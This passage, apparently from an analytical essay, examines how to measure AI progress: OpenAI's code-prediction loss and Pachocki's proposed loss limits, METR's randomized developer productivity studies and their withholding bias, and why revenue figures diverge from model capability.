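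Newport's claim that pretraining brought smaller gains after GPT-4 fits this flat stretch fairly well, but it doesn't fit the steep drop in loss that followed in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and partly to automation.

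The date of the speed-up therefore depends on the measure. The ECI starts rising faster in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. The loss of OpenAI's flagships barely changed from one model to the next until late 2025, then dropped. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but says OpenAI admits the dataset is small. Some of the sampling error should cancel out, since every model predicts the same files, but a small dataset is more likely to favour a model whose training data happened to resemble it.

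Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. Setting a limit requires only an ordinal scale, which is less than measuring a trend requires. But a limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly equally capable. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, which would have to cover everything that happens after pretraining.

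*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a lower loss does not even guarantee more correct answers. Suppose a test has two possible answers to each question. Model A is right eight times in ten and always gives its answer a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.50. Model B is right nine times in ten but always gives its answer 99.9%. Its loss is higher, at 0.69, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

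### How large is a drop of 0.07?

No model can reach a loss of zero on real code, because some of it is unpredictable. For example, a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file determines which. Nobody knows how much of the loss comes from such choices. Pachocki lists this unknown minimum as another limitation.

He expects further major abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. The table shows how much of the avoidable error each step removes, under three guesses about how much error is unavoidable.

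| Assumed floor | 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 48% | 44% |

The last step reduces raw loss slightly less than the first. But if the floor is 0.60, the last step removes more than twice as large a share of the avoidable error. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be right, but then a flattening curve could accompany either slow or fast progress, and we couldn't tell which from the loss alone.

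*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to human reaction time. Reaction time has a true zero, so someone who responds in half the time is twice as fast, but that doesn't make them twice as clever. Similarly, a 23% smaller compressed file is a precise measure of prediction, but how prediction relates to capability is still unknown.

### Predicted, or noticed afterwards?

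Pachocki acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

This weakens the link between 0.76 and mathematics. When a loss falls over the years, any ability that appears during that time can be matched to some value afterwards. Later training and inference budgets were changing too, and Mowshowitz objects that the lower loss need not have caused the jump in mathematics. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 barely tests the link, because Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, so almost any impressive ability would fit.

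A real test would be to predict in advance the loss at which a given ability will appear. Another would be to take two base models with the same loss from different developers, give both the same further training, and compare their abilities. MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol would suit the second test, though Microsoft and OpenAI would have to cooperate.

### The argument for money

After rejecting every capability scale as a measure of the size of AI progress, Lewis settles on economic indicators as the least bad summary. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, whereas it is hard to say whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is.

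The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, too, agreed to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence in economic terms, with a target of a $100 billion return on investment. Pachocki himself defined it partly in economic terms, as models that deliver commercial results and do research on their own.

Economic value is a difficult yardstick because it covers several quantities that have not moved together. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to see. Productivity is closer to what people usually mean by useful AI, and METR has tried to measure it directly.

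### METR's developer studies

METR's time horizons come from models working alone on set tasks. Its productivity studies instead follow experienced open-source developers on their own projects. The developers describe each task before starting it, are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on it, and record how long it takes. Randomizing should keep the easy tasks from falling mostly into one group.

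METR (2026) gives the results of both rounds. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Study | Developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second round covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. For the returning developers, the central estimates imply that AI went from reducing the number of tasks finished per hour by 16% to increasing it by 22%, an improvement by a factor of about 1.45. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizons rose from about one hour to about five hours.

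The 1.45 figure is very uncertain, and METR considers the new data unreliable for measuring the true effect. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

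The measured benefit of AI can be much too small if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer submits only 20 of the 40, the measured saving is 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, also suggests that withholding lowers the measured saving. It estimated a saving of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, the ones they had most reason to withhold.

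Timing tasks has also become harder. A developer may start an AI agent on one task and do something else while it works, so it is unclear how many hours the first task took. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR believes the real speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and has grown since early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

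METR is considering using fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Either design would be a new version of the test, so its results would not simply continue the series from 2025.

A fivefold longer horizon and a 1.45-fold gain in output can both be correct. Developers may first use AI to make their work more pleasant, as Lewis suggests, or may need time to learn how to use it. Work can also change more than the time horizon would predict. By his account, coding agents have transformed software work, yet the time-horizon curve stayed on trend when they arrived. Perhaps earlier models were already good enough and the products built around them came later.

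### Two ways to count the same sales

Companies can count the same sales in different ways, so revenue figures also come in different versions, although revenue looks easier to measure than productivity because companies count it anyway.

A partner that sells access to a developer's model keeps part of what the customer pays. The developer can count the whole payment as revenue or only the part it receives. Suppose a company sells $30 billion a year directly and $40 billion through partners, who keep half. Its revenue is $70 billion if it counts the whole payment and $50 billion if it counts only its part. A chart that switched from the first method to the second would show revenue falling by 29%, even if sales had not changed. Comparing two companies that use different methods would be just as misleading.

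Multiplying every lower figure by 1.4 makes the two series comparable only while partner sales remain the same share of total sales. If the company's direct sales grow by 50% and its partner sales double, revenue grows by 79% under the first rule and 70% under the second, and both growth rates are correct.

Another choice is whether to annualize revenue, which usually means multiplying one recent month's sales by twelve. The result can differ widely from what the company earned over the past year.

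### Why revenue and capability part ways

Better models are often cheaper. In July 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reported that Sol scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's index at an average cost of $1.04 per task, while Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75. If customers switched to Sol, they would get nearly the same performance for 62% less, and the industry's revenue would fall unless they bought at least 2.6 times as many tasks. A few months later, Mowshowitz's *AI #188* described a similar case, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI pitched as approaching the quality of its Astra model at a much lower price. Open-weight models are the extreme case, since people who run them on their own computers may pay the developer nothing.

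Economists normally correct for this by dividing revenue by a price index. But Zhu's index fell by about 10% a year without a quality adjustment and by about 52% with one. If revenue stayed flat, customers would have received 11% more AI service after a year by the first figure and about twice as much by the second. The quality adjustment also relies on benchmark scores, so it brings back the problem that measuring progress in money was supposed to avoid.

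Revenue and capability can grow at different rates because adoption takes time. If a model stays the same for a year while its paying customers go from one million to three million, revenue triples without any gain in capability. Revenue can also lag behind capability if a much better model comes out and customers need months to find uses for it. A company's sales also depend on its rivals, so two models of nearly equal ability can earn very different amounts if most customers prefer the slightly better one.

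Subsidies make revenue a less reliable measure of value. Suppose a developer spends $4 to run a task but charges $1, with investors covering the difference. The sale adds $1 to revenue whether the customer would have paid $5 or only $1.50. In the first case, revenue understates the value of the work by $4. In the second, the work is worth less than it costs to run, and the sale would disappear if the investors stopped paying. Revenue can also be circular, as when a supplier invests in an AI company that spends the money on the supplier's products.

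The evidence closest to Lewis's argument would be how much more customers pay for a better model when the older one is still on sale at an unsubsidized price. Even then, the premium would depend on how much money customers have and what they use the upgrade for, which might be very different for a hospital and a student.
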